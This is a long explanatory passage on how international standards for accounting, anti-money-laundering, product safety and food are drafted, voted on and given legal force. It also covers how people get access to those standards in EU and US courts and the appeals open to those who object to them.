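In 2008 the Trustees of the IASB's parent foundation, who raise the IASB's money and oversee how it works, allowed it to suspend the procedures they were responsible for protecting. At the time the Trustees chose their own successors, so no public authority had formal power over them. They had proposed changing this before October 2008, and in 2009 the foundation created a Monitoring Board of securities regulators and other public authorities, including the SEC, Japan's Financial Services Agency and the European Commission. The Monitoring Board approves the appointment of Trustees, reviews their work and can refer issues to the IASB, but it cannot veto a standard.

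The Trustees answer to the Monitoring Board. The Board might not have prevented the events of 2008, because the Commission, which applied the pressure, is a member. But membership does mean that the Commission meets with regulators who might object.

The due-process handbook, in which the Trustees set out the steps the IASB must follow, is the more specific safeguard. The Board must publish a draft of any new standard or amendment and normally allow at least 120 days for comments. In exceptional circumstances it can allow fewer than 30 days if three quarters of the Trustees agree, but it can no longer skip consultation altogether. Soon after the 2008 amendment, The Accountant quoted a Board member promising no further changes without due process. The IASB kept to this in April 2020, when landlords were granting tenants relief during the pandemic. It gave the public 14 days to comment on a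 change to lease accounting and issued the final text less than three weeks later. Such a short comment period favours large firms with accounting departments, but it is better than no consultation. The handbook does not bind the Commission, which can still leave out parts of a standard.

### Money laundering and the grey list

In its 40 recommendations, the FATF asks countries, among other things, to make money laundering a crime and to require banks to verify customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. National legislatures turn these recommendations into law. The FATF has about 40 members, but regional bodies that apply the same standards bring the network to more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF (2026)).

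*Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study by Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) for the Inter-American Development Bank, describes how a mutual evaluation works. About five experts from other countries study the country's laws and then visit for around ten working days. They grade the laws against each FATF recommendation and also rate the country's effectiveness on 11 outcomes, because a country can pass a law that fully meets a recommendation and never prosecute anyone under it. At least 27 weeks after the visit, the FATF's plenary meeting discusses their report and decides its final wording.

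A country with serious failings usually has a year to correct them. If it does not, the FATF negotiates an action plan with it and places it on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list. A country that refuses to agree a plan, or makes too little progress, may go on the blacklist, and the FATF then asks other countries to take measures against it.

The grey list itself prohibits nothing, but supervisors tell the firms they oversee to stay up to date with it. New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs does so in *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). EU law also requires banks to make extra checks on transactions with countries on a Commission list that largely follows the FATF's. These checks cost money, so a bank may decide that doing business with a small country is no longer worth the expense.

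### What a listing costs

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to measure how listing by the FATF affects capital inflows. Countries with weak institutions are more likely to be listed and also less attractive to investors, so a simple comparison would attribute the effect of weak institutions to the list. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which the FATF had listed at some point. They assembled 2,842 possible control variables, including combinations and transformations of exchange rates, growth forecasts, credit ratings and American interest rates. Using lasso, a method that drops variables that add little to a prediction, they selected the controls that predicted capital inflows and then those that predicted listing. They then estimated the effect of listing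 with an ordinary regression that held both sets constant.

Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3 to 3.6 per cent.

The estimated 7.6 per cent fall in inflows is a share of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter, would receive $760 million less in a quarter. Reading the figure as a share of annual GDP would wrongly give about $3 billion. The estimate covers the period from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it, and shrinks to 4.8 per cent if the period is only one quarter on each side. Inflows also recovered after the initial fall, so multiplying the quarterly loss by the years a country spends on the list would overstate the total.

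Another weakness is that quarters around a listing make up only about 0.7 per cent of the observations. Resampling to give them more weight left the estimate between 6.3 and 7.5 per cent, but it could not add new countries. The controls also include credit ratings but no direct measure of corruption or political upheaval. If a scandal drives investors away and also leads to a listing, the method may attribute part of the scandal's effect to the FATF.

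Lagarda and Verastegui repeated the exercise with 86 countries, 45 of them listed, and data on bank transactions as well as capital flows. They found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, at most about a third of the IMF paper's estimate. They also tested for a sudden break at the date of publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After a country left the list, it recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. Since the two teams used different samples and controls, the gap between their estimates is a better guide to the uncertainty than either confidence interval. Both teams found that listing reduces inflows, but the newer estimate of the size deserves more weight because it is based on more listings and a direct test of the timing.

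Neither study shows that the list reduces money laundering, and Lagarda and Verastegui say so about their own. Other evidence suggests that laws often change more than practice does. The FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries were rated low for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. The plenary responded by agreeing on more tailored assessments for such countries. It also removed four jurisdictions from the list, leaving 18 by Sky News Arabia's count.

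Powerful countries can ignore a recommendation at less risk. In 2016 assessors rated the United States non-compliant on the rule that authorities must be able to find out who really owns a company, but the country had too few failings overall to face listing. Congress passed a law on company ownership in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners. The FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and planned to publish it in December.

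### The public step in the three systems

| Standard | Who makes it law | What they can change | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Regulators or legislators, usually after public consultation | Any part of it | A poor published grade |
| Accounting, in the EU | The Commission, subject to a committee of member states, the Parliament and the Council | They can leave parts out | Accounts that are harder to compare with those of foreign companies |
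| Money laundering | National legislatures | The wording, but assessors grade the result | Possible listing and a loss of foreign money |

A standard binds less when officials have more freedom over whether and how to adopt it. American regulators could rewrite the Basel package because they faced few consequences for doing so. Legislatures are under much more pressure when their country is on the grey list or at risk of joining it. In September 2020, Pakistan's government was trying to get off the list. After the opposition-controlled Senate rejected several bills, the government put them to a joint sitting of parliament, which passed them the same day. Parliament formally made the choice, but members who doubted the bills had to weigh their objections against the consequences of staying on the list.

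European endorsement lies between these cases. It is the only one of the three in which a public authority examines each finished text against fixed legal criteria. This makes it the most orderly check, but it works well only when officials use it after the experts have consulted the public. In 2008 the finance ministers settled the result before the IASB wrote the text, so when the EU took advice, voted and adopted the text within two days, it was examining a change it had ordered itself.

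## Who takes part in writing standards, and who has the deciding vote

A committee has usually settled most of a standard's content before a public authority gives the standard legal force, so anyone who wants a lower limit or a different test has the best chance of getting it during drafting. National standards bodies vote on ISO, CEN and CENELEC drafts, governments vote in Codex, and the IASB's own members vote on accounting standards. Many others can attend or comment but cannot vote.

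### From proposal to publication in ISO

ISO/IEC (2026) sets out the procedure, which for the first time is the same in both organisations. Each national body chooses its role in each committee. Participating members (P-members) must vote on the committee's proposals and drafts and contribute to its meetings. Observing members (O-members) receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings. A national body that takes neither role can still vote on the last two drafts.

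Suppose that one national body proposes an international standard with the 65 °C limit for oven walls.

1. **Proposal.** The P-members vote by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks. Two thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four of them (five in larger committees) must name experts to do the work.
2. **Working draft.** The experts form a working group and write until they reach consensus. They act in a personal capacity and not as national delegates, though ISO and the IEC recommend that they stay in close contact with the body that appointed them.
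3. **Committee draft.** P-members and O-members comment for at least eight weeks, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether the P-members have reached consensus. Committees can skip this stage.
4. **Enquiry draft.** All national bodies vote over 12 weeks.
5. **Final draft.** All national bodies vote again, over six weeks, on a text that they can no longer change. If the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication.

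ISO and the IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to a year.

Each national body prepares its position through a mirror committee, a domestic group that follows the international work. According to ISO, members circulate the enquiry draft as widely as possible at home and base the national vote on the comments. That vote does not show how divided the mirror committee was. If seven oven makers and two laboratories support the draft's 65 °C limit and a consumer advocate wants 55 °C, the country still votes yes. A company with subsidiaries in five countries can try to influence five mirror committees and place an expert in the working group through each. Committees may limit the number of experts per country, but the rules set no limit per company.

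The chair has a good deal of discretion in deciding whether there is consensus. Sustained opposition prevents consensus only if it comes from an "important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leadership decides case by case which interests are concerned and whether the objectors are an important part of them. If it finds sustained opposition, it must try in good faith to resolve the dispute, but it may go ahead if that fails. If the leadership treated the consumer advocate's objection as minor, it could record the objection in the minutes and continue, and she would have to appeal.

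The secretariat also has influence outside the voting. It prepares the drafts, arranges how the committee handles comments, and nominates the chair. A national body runs the secretariat and must have the resources to do so. Chairs and secretariats must set aside their national positions, and the chair has no vote. But the countries that can afford to run secretariats also choose the people who draw up the agendas, and a small group including Germany, the United States, Japan, France, Britain and China holds most of these posts in ISO.

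### How a draft can fail

An enquiry or final draft must pass two tests. At least two thirds of the votes cast by P-members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast, including those of other national bodies, may be against. Abstentions do not count. Suppose that the oven draft receives these votes:

| National bodies | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| P-members of the committee | 14 | 6 |
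| All others | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 9 |

The draft passes the two-thirds test, because 14 of the 20 P-members (70 per cent) support it, but fails the one-quarter test, because 9 of the 30 votes (30 per cent) are against. If this is the enquiry draft, the chair can send a revised version to another vote, return it to the committee for comments, or turn it into a technical specification, a document with a lower status. The committee can also cancel the project.

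But ISO and the IEC discard negative votes that come without technical comments. If two of the three opponents outside the committee gave no technical reason, 7 of 28 votes are against, exactly a quarter, and the same draft passes. A country that thinks a thousand burns a year is too many therefore has to put its objection in technical terms, for example by proposing a lower temperature and a test method. That is harder for a national body without engineers who work on ovens.

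Votes from countries that took no part in the drafting can also get a draft approved. If only the P-members had voted, 30 per cent of the votes would have been against and the draft would have failed. Four more votes in favour, from any countries, would lower that share to 25 per cent, which is low enough for the draft to pass.

### Weighted votes in Europe

Each ISO member has one vote, whatever the size of its country. CEN and CENELEC also give each member one vote but add a second count that favours large countries. Under the internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026), a European standard passes in CEN if at least 55 per cent of the votes cast are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65 per cent of the population of all countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71 per cent of weighted votes.

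CEN has 34 national members, and five of them (Britain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Serbia and North Macedonia) are outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Under the amendment mentioned earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022), only national standards bodies may accept the Commission's request, accept the new projects needed to fulfil it, or adopt, revise or withdraw the standard. Legislators said that the European organisations were working more closely with international stakeholders, and that national bodies were best placed to protect the EU's interests and values. Their main concern was ETSI, where companies are members. The Commission had complained in 2022 that some multinationals had more votes there than bodies representing whole countries.

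To comply with Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, CEN and CENELEC now count votes twice on standards requested by the European Commission. One count covers all members, and the other covers only the national bodies of EEA countries, which CEN-CENELEC's *The new EU Reg. 2022/2480 and its impact on CEN and CENELEC* (2023) calls "Blue-type" members. If the two counts differ, the EEA count decides, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*.

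Whether the Commission requested a standard can decide the result. Suppose that Germany, France and Italy vote against a draft in CEN and the other 31 members support it. The three opponents have about 211 million of the members' roughly 628 million people, so the countries in favour have about 66 per cent of the population. If the Commission did not request the standard, it passes, and all 34 members, including the three opponents, must adopt it as a national standard. If the Commission did request it, CEN also counts the EEA members alone, and the draft fails that count because the countries in favour have only about 54 per cent of the population. The draft then goes to CEN's Technical Board, which manages the standards programme. If the Board cannot agree, the EEA members decide by weighted vote, and the same three countries can defeat the draft.

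The 2022 amendment reduced the voting power of companies and of countries outside the EEA, but it did not regulate how a national body reaches its position. Many national bodies are private associations whose committees consist largely of industry engineers. Whether they protect the public interest, as legislators expect them to, depends on who sits on those committees.

### One vote for each government in Codex

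The members of Codex are governments and the EU, and each government has one vote, whatever its country's population or food exports. The EU can vote on behalf of its member states, with as many votes as it has member states present. Expert panels convened by the two parent agencies assess the health risks, and a draft then normally goes through an eight-step procedure with two rounds of comments. The Commission must try to reach consensus, but if it cannot, it can adopt a standard by a simple majority of the votes cast.

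Neither of the close Codex votes described earlier would have met ISO's thresholds. About 47 per cent of the votes were against the hormone standards in 1995, and about 49 per cent were against the ractopamine limits in 2012. Both standards would also have fallen short of the 55 per cent in favour that CEN requires. A large minority can block a standard at ISO or CEN, while at Codex a bare majority can adopt one even when a group of importing countries wants no standard at all.

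Attendance also matters when a simple majority decides. Codex had about 150 members in 1995, so the 33 governments that voted for the hormone standards were less than a quarter of the membership. In 2012, 136 of about 185 members voted for or against ractopamine.

### Attending, commenting, getting an answer and voting

Standards bodies often describe themselves as open to everyone, but openness can mean any of four rights. A right to attend lets a group hear the discussion and usually speak. A right to comment lets it submit objections. A right to an answer obliges the committee to explain how it dealt with those objections. A right to vote lets the group affect the vote count.

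The 2012 Regulation requires CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to encourage and facilitate the participation of small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. Its Annex III sets the conditions an organisation must meet to receive EU money for representing them. The Commission gives regular grants to four such organisations: ANEC for consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation for workers, the Environmental Coalition on Standards for environmental interests, and Small Business Standards for small firms.

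At CEN and CENELEC, these groups are partner organisations. Each may send one observer to the Technical Board and, with the Board's approval, one to a particular committee. Only national members vote, as CEN-CENELEC's *Structure and governance* confirms for CEN's General Assembly. According to a recital of the 2012 Regulation, the duty to involve these groups does not entitle them to vote unless a standards body's own rules do.

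Anyone can comment on a draft European standard during the enquiry. Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted* explains that the national members collect these comments and the technical committee analyses them. Fewer commenters have a right to an answer. In its report under the Regulation, CEN stated that it had replied to all comments from national bodies, the other European standards bodies, the Commission and the secretariat of the European Free Trade Association. That list does not include consumer groups or members of the public.

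ISO gives some outside organisations a stronger right to have their comments answered. An international non-profit association can apply for a category A liaison with a committee, which lets it attend meetings, propose new standards and appoint experts. The committee must treat the association's comments in the same way as those of national bodies, but the association has no vote. Two thirds of the P-members voting must approve its application, and its membership must be open worldwide or across a broad region, which excludes most local campaign groups.

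| Who | Attend | Comment | Get an answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category A liaison in ISO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annex III group in CEN or CENELEC | As an observer, with approval for each committee | Yes | Not guaranteed by the Regulation | No |
| European Commission in CEN or CENELEC | As an observer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Observer organisation in Codex | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member of the public, on a European draft | Only through a national body | Yes | Not guaranteed by the Regulation | No |
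| Company or investor, at the IASB | Can watch public meetings | Yes | The Board explains its response to the main points | No |

The Commission has more power than the other groups in the table, because it can refuse to cite the finished standard.

In *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024), ANEC and the European consumer organisation BEUC argue that even with these rights, civil society's participation is marginal, and they distinguish access to a committee from effective participation in it. They want a right to chair technical committees, more public funding and free participation at national level. Both organisations would gain from these changes, and they support their claim of marginal influence more with argument than with measurement.

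### Why firms from some countries win

For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli tried to measure influence over standards by surveying companies. They surveyed senior finance executives of listed companies in the United States, Britain, France and Germany about the IASB, and companies' standards specialists in the United States and several European countries about ISO and the IEC. They asked how the companies learned about proposed standards, how they tried to change them and how often they succeeded.

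American companies did comparatively well at the IASB and comparatively badly in ISO and the IEC. The size of the American economy does not easily explain the difference, since it was the same in both cases. Büthe and Mattli explained it by how well each country's domestic system fitted the international one. In product standards, hundreds of American organisations compete, and ANSI coordinates them only loosely. A European country typically has one national body that learns of a proposal early, gathers its companies' views and presents a single position. In accounting, the United States had decades of experience with one private standard-setter, FASB, while Germany created a comparable body only in 1998.

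The reversal between the two fields is the best evidence for this theory, because an explanation based on wealth or diplomatic power would predict success in both. The measure of influence is weaker, because companies reported their own success, and a specialist whose job is to influence standards has reason to overstate it. The surveys also reflect the first decade of this century, before Chinese companies became prominent in these bodies.

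China seems to fit the theory well, since its government and companies coordinate closely. *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* (2023) describes a Chinese proposal at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with 193 member states and about 900 companies and other organisations as sector members. In 2019 Huawei, two Chinese telephone companies and a Chinese ministry proposed that the ITU study a replacement for the internet's basic protocols. About 100 Chinese participants attended a meeting on the subject in December 2020, and Burundi declared support on behalf of ten African countries. All EU member states, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan objected. The ITU study group considering the proposal found no consensus at its next plenary meeting and ended the discussion.

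Coordination and numbers brought the proposal forward but were not enough to get it adopted against another coordinated group. This was one case, and governments had reason to follow it closely because the proposal had obvious political implications. A large delegation may have more influence on an ordinary test method that foreign ministries are not following.

### Developing countries

Any national body can become a participating member (P-member) of an ISO committee, but it has to pay for its own participation. Under the current rules, a P-member that misses two successive meetings and has no expert in the technical work becomes an observing member (O-member) if it does not resume participation after a reminder. Attending online counts, so a national body can avoid travel costs, but it still has to pay for an engineer's time. An O-member can still vote on the last two drafts, but its vote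 counts only toward the rule that no more than one-quarter of the votes cast may be negative.

Studies suggest that this cost keeps many countries away. *Who Develops ISO Standards?* (Morrison and Morikawa, 2004) found that developing countries, consumers and environmental groups were poorly represented in ISO's work compared with industry. *Cracking the Codex* (Avery, Drake and Lang, 1993) counted the people who attended Codex meetings between 1989 and 1991 and found that about a quarter represented industry and about one in a hundred represented public-interest groups. Such counts are old and measure presence rather than influence, and one well-prepared delegate may change a text more than many others who attend.

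Both organisations have since tried to widen participation. ISO encourages richer and poorer countries to share the leadership of committees. In 2003 the parent agencies of Codex set up a fund that has paid for delegates from developing countries to attend its meetings. The fund may be one reason many more governments voted on ractopamine than on hormones.

The broadest attempt at wide participation was ISO 26000, a guide to social responsibility published in 2010. National bodies from Sweden and Brazil led the work, and each country could appoint experts from six groups, which included consumers, labour and non-governmental organisations. About 450 experts from 99 countries took part. In the final vote, 66 national bodies voted in favour and 5, including those of the United States and India, voted against.

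The result had little legal weight. The text offers guidance, contains no requirements that a certifier could check, and states that it should not be interpreted as an international standard for the purposes of WTO law. Negotiators gave up the effects that make other standards contentious, so their agreement does not show that so many people could agree on a binding limit. Broad agreement can be harder to reach when a rule is mandatory, which is also when broad participation matters most.

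Little research has followed a single draft closely enough to show whether outsiders changed it. One study that did, *Energy Efficiency Standards* (2020), used documents and stakeholder interviews to compare the IEC's claims about its process with how the IEC developed a standard on television energy use. It found the process inadequate by the standards of democratic governance, but left open that it may work for gathering technical expertise.

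### Letters to the accounting board

Researchers can study influence on accounting standards more directly, because the IASB publishes the letters it receives on its drafts. Jorissen, Lybaert, Orens and van der Tas (2012) analysed several thousand letters from 2002 to 2006. Companies that prepare accounts, audit firms and national standard-setters wrote most of them. Investors wrote few, although the IASB writes its standards mainly for them. A later study by the same researchers, using data from 1995 to 2007, found that participation was uneven between countries and linked this partly to how familiar people were with private standard-setting.

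One reason for the imbalance is that a rule can cost a single company millions, while its benefit is spread over so many shareholders that none gains enough to justify writing a letter. Oven buyers are in the same position, and would be even if every committee welcomed them.

Writing most of the letters does not guarantee success. In 2004 the IASB required companies to count share options given to employees as an expense, over the objections of many companies. Giner and Arce (2012) studied the letters sent on that standard and found that companies and consultants lobbied most actively but did not dominate the outcome. The IASB's members are full-time and salaried, so they can disregard a majority of letters more easily than a committee of industry volunteers can disregard their own employers.

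Comment letters also show only part of the lobbying. A sample of them would miss the pressure from European ministers in October 2008, because the IASB did not ask for letters then. A study of letters alone would therefore understate the influence of people who can contact the chair directly.

### Who supplies the expertise and the money

Defenders of the committees reply that industry's large share of the seats is natural. Oven makers know, as few others do, which insulation survives years of use and what it costs. Manufacturers also pay the salaries and travel costs of the experts they send. Standards bodies get most of their income from membership fees and sales of standards, as ANEC and BEUC acknowledge, so their main funders are the people who use the texts. A committee without manufacturers might write a standard that nobody could meet and that manufacturers would ignore. The European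 Commission similarly described standardisation to the EU's ombudsman as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus.

This reply is persuasive for much of the work. Only people who test ovens can say whether a sensor placed near the door gives repeatable results, and consumers lose nothing if manufacturers pay to find out. The reply is weaker for the choice between 65 °C and 55 °C, which no test result can settle. Paying for the meeting does not give manufacturers a better claim to decide this than the people who would be burned.

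The argument from payment also changes once a standard carries legal weight. A company that helps write a cited European standard gains from the presumption of conformity. The state supplies that benefit, so the public has a reason to ask who wrote the text, even if companies paid for all the drafting.

Committees would still depend on industry's knowledge if more seats were added. A consumer advocate who wants the three-second test to protect toddlers needs laboratory results to persuade engineers that it is practical. CEN and CENELEC have several hundred technical committees, and the four EU-funded groups can follow only some of them closely. Public money would probably have more effect if it also paid for independent laboratory tests, so that the committee need not rely on manufacturers' figures for the cost of a cooler wall.

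## Access to the text, complaints and court review

A consumer group that failed to get the 65 °C limit in an oven standard lowered during drafting can still complain about the finished standard or go to court. Either way, it first has to read the text, and most standards bodies charge for a copy.

### Why standards bodies sell their texts

Employers pay the engineers on a committee, but the standards body must still fund its secretariat, editors, meetings and voting systems. Kanevskaia observes in *Is it really all about the money?* that standards bodies rely on sales to finance their work.

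Standards bodies vary widely in how much of their income comes from sales. Germany's national body, DIN, has for years earned well over half of its budget itself, mostly through its publishing company. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes the electrical code that most American states adopt, has earned most of its income from publications. ISO relies on membership fees and sales.

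According to CircleID's *Recent Advancements in the Rights to Public Knowledge*, an opinion piece by a critic of paywalls, CEN and CENELEC standards often cost more than five euros a page. At five euros a page, a 40-page oven standard would cost €200, and buying three other standards of the same length that it refers to would bring the total to €800. A manufacturer that sells 200,000 ovens a year could recover this by adding less than half a cent to the price of each oven, but a parent whose child was burned would have to pay the full €800 to find out whether the oven met the limit.

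ETSI publishes its standards online for free because members' fees pay for the work. But those members include the companies whose voting power the Commission complained about in 2022. A body that doesn't sell its standards needs other funding, and its funders may expect influence in return. Selling standards also creates a problem, because many firms have little choice but to buy a standard once a law refers to it. A body that depends on sales therefore has a financial reason to seek such references.

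### The right to read a cited standard

In 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org from California and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three concerned toys, and the fourth described a test for nickel. They relied on Regulation 1049/2001, which lets people request documents that EU institutions hold. The Commission refused under an exception that protects commercial interests, including intellectual property. In 2021 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, upheld the refusal.

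On 5 March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (C-588/21 P), the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. The exception does not apply when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Court found such an interest because a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law, as it had held in *James Elliott*, and the rule of law requires that people can find out what the law is. A parent who doubts that a toy is safe needs to know what its maker had to do to obtain the presumption of conformity. The case for disclosure was stronger still for the nickel test, which EU chemicals law required firms to use.

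The two groups had also argued that a text forming part of the law cannot be under copyright. The Court did not decide this, since the public interest was enough to settle the case. CEN and CENELEC stressed that the question was left undecided in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), published on the day of the judgment. A legal commentator took a much broader view in Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024), arguing that the EU must now publish harmonised standards without waiting for a request and that their copyright is in doubt.

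The outcome of the case fits the narrow reading, because the Court annulled a refusal to hand over four documents but did not order anyone to publish them. The Court's reasoning supports a broader reading. If people need access because the law affects them, it is odd to make each of them request it from the Commission first.

The journalist Fortuna (2024) reported that the ruling could slow a lucrative business for standards bodies. The bodies have tried to comply without giving up sales. National standards bodies set up access platforms, according to *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’*, a note from IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software.

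The right of access begins only after a standard has been cited. During an ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards, the European Commission maintained that drafts and minutes have no legal effects, and that it must refuse to release them where disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Someone who suspects that the oven committee ignored a study of burns can therefore read the limit but not the committee's discussion of it.

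### The cigarette tests

A 2014 European directive limits how much tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide a cigarette may emit and prescribes ISO methods for measuring them. In the ISO tests, a machine smokes the cigarette with the tiny ventilation holes in the filter left open. Smokers cover some of those holes with their fingers and lips, so less air dilutes the smoke. Campaigners claim in TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* that real smoking releases, on average, two to three times as much of the three substances.

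In 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against smoking by young people asked the national product safety authority to enforce the cigarette emission limits using a more realistic method. The authority refused, and a Rotterdam court referred questions to the Court of Justice, which answered them in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20) in February 2022. The Court upheld the directive's reference to the ISO method. Agence Europe reported that authorities could enforce the method against manufacturers, who can obtain the texts through their national standards bodies. But authorities could not enforce it against the public at large, because the EU had never published it in the *Official Journal*.

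The foundation had also objected that the tobacco industry helped to write the ISO method, although the World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty requires governments to protect their policies from the industry's interests. The Court held that the treaty does not forbid all industry participation, so the industry's role in ISO did not by itself invalidate the reference. Anyone challenging a standard on this ground would presumably have to show how the industry's participation changed it.

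The Rotterdam court decided that the ISO method did not bind the foundation and conflicted with the directive because it ignored the covered holes. On appeal, a higher Dutch court asked what should happen if the foundation had been able to read the ISO texts. The Court of Justice answered on 21 April 2026 in case C-155/24. According to its press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), individuals must have access to the standards that is "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The EU must bear the cost of providing it, in particular where the standards are under copyright.

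The foundation still lost. The operative part of the *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) confirms that people who have had access to the authentic text cannot use the lack of publication to demand a different test. The Dutch appeal court then annulled the Rotterdam ruling in a final decision (Blik op Nieuws, *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten*).

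Free access lets the public check cigarettes against the ISO method, but it gives nobody a right to a better method. It even removes an argument that critics had used since 2022, because a government can now defeat a challenge like the foundation's by letting the challenger read the text. Changing the test is up to EU legislators and the Commission, which can adapt the measurement methods under the directive.

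CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment because it leaves copyright untouched, and the Court did again decline to rule on copyright. But it will be hard to provide a "general" system of free access by answering requests one at a time. The revision that the Commission proposed in October 2026 includes free repositories for harmonised standards, which would come closer to what the Court described. Someone would then have to replace any lost sales revenue, and the judgment makes the EU budget the obvious source.

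### The action by ISO and IEC

On 27 September 2024 the Commission decided to release ISO and IEC standards to people who had requested them under the same regulation. ISO and the IEC asked the General Court to annul that decision in case T-631/24. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025) contains a summary of their arguments:

- The 2024 judgment concerned harmonised standards only, and the Commission never assessed whether the public interest also requires disclosure of international ones.
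- Disclosure harms the EU's international relations, because WTO members rely on ISO and the IEC and do not expect them to work for free.
- The Commission took their intellectual property without fair compensation and without consulting them.
- It was prepared to send copies to anyone in the world, including people not subject to EU law.

The General Court does not appear to have ruled yet. The cigarette judgment has weakened the first argument, at least for standards that EU law requires people to use, since that case concerned ISO methods. The claim for compensation looks stronger now that the Court of Justice has held that the EU must bear the cost of access. The two bodies also have a good point about international standards that no EU law refers to. These have no legal effects in the EU, so the rule of law is no reason to disclose them.

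### Copyright in the United States

American courts have treated access as a copyright question. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not own the copyright in the official notes to its legal code, because legislators count as the notes' authors. That reasoning doesn't easily extend to standards, whose authors are private engineers.

*ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023) dealt with standards directly. Public.Resource.Org had posted hundreds of standards online, and ASTM International, the NFPA and a society of heating engineers sued it in 2013. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled ten years later that posting a standard which the law incorporates by reference, without charging for it, is fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The judges weighed four factors:

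- Public.Resource.Org earned nothing from the copies and wanted to tell people what the law was.
- The texts had legal force, which placed them at the edge of what copyright protects.
- It had copied whole standards, but the whole text was the law.
- The publishers had not proved that they lost sales.

On the last factor, ASTM's sales had grown over the 15 years that the group had been posting standards. This is some of the best evidence on whether free access would ruin the sales model, though it may not predict the effect of an official free edition. Regulations often refer to old editions, while firms pay for the current one and for a convenient format.

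As CircleID also notes, the appeals court did not decide whether incorporation ends copyright. The court did not require agencies or publishers to post anything either. A European reader can demand a cited standard from the Commission, while an American reader depends on a volunteer whom the courts will protect, or on whatever access the agency considers reasonable.

The law is less settled on whether the defence also covers businesses. UpCodes, a company that hosts building codes and sells extra features to architects, posted ASTM standards that those codes refer to. In October 2024 a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to order UpCodes to stop while the case continued, finding that its fair-use defence would probably succeed. ASTM appealed.

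Publishers have also turned to Congress. Under the Pro Codes Act, first introduced in 2022, a standard incorporated into law would keep its copyright if the publisher let everyone read it online for free. In July 2024 the bill won a majority in the House of Representatives but not the two thirds that its fast-track procedure required, and sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Supporters say it gives the public access and preserves the income that pays for the next edition. Libraries and open-access groups object that publishers could prevent people from copying the read-only pages or searching them properly, which would leave private bodies in control of how people use the law.

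### Appeals inside ISO and CEN

A national body can appeal against a decision of an ISO or IEC committee, but an individual expert cannot. A consumer advocate who lost an argument in the oven committee would therefore have to persuade her national body to appeal. Appeals from a subcommittee go to its parent committee, appeals from a committee go to the technical management board, and the organisation's council board makes the final decision. Each step has a time limit.

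A participating member may appeal on the ground that the committee broke the rules, or that its decision is not in the best interests of international trade or of public concerns such as safety, health or the environment. As worded, the second ground would cover a complaint that 65 °C is too hot. But the boards consider a complaint about a draft that has gone to a vote only if it raises a question of principle or if the draft could damage the organisation's reputation. This prevents a country that lost a vote from reopening it on appeal, but it also means that a complaint that a limit is slightly too lax will rarely be heard.

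The best-known appeals concerned Office Open XML, the file format of Microsoft's office software. In 2008 the national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela complained about a meeting that had five days to deal with about a thousand proposed changes to a draft of some 6,000 pages. Delegates settled most of the changes in a single vote, without discussion. The management boards of ISO and the IEC decided not to take the appeals further, and the standard appeared that November. The boards belonged to the organisations whose procedure was in question, and no outside tribunal could review their decision.

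CEN and CENELEC have a similar series of appeals. Their Technical Board hears appeals against a committee, and their Administrative Board hears appeals against the Technical Board. The right to appeal belongs mainly to national members. For a standard that the Commission has requested, a formal objection is usually a better remedy for a government, because an official outside the standards body has to answer it.

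### ANSI's audits and appeals

In the United States, anyone with a direct and material interest, such as a company or consumer group, can appeal a standard that harms them. They appeal first to the standards developer, one of more than 200 that ANSI accredits. If they lose, they can appeal to ANSI, which has one panel for the approval of standards and another for accreditation, and then to ANSI's Appeals Board.

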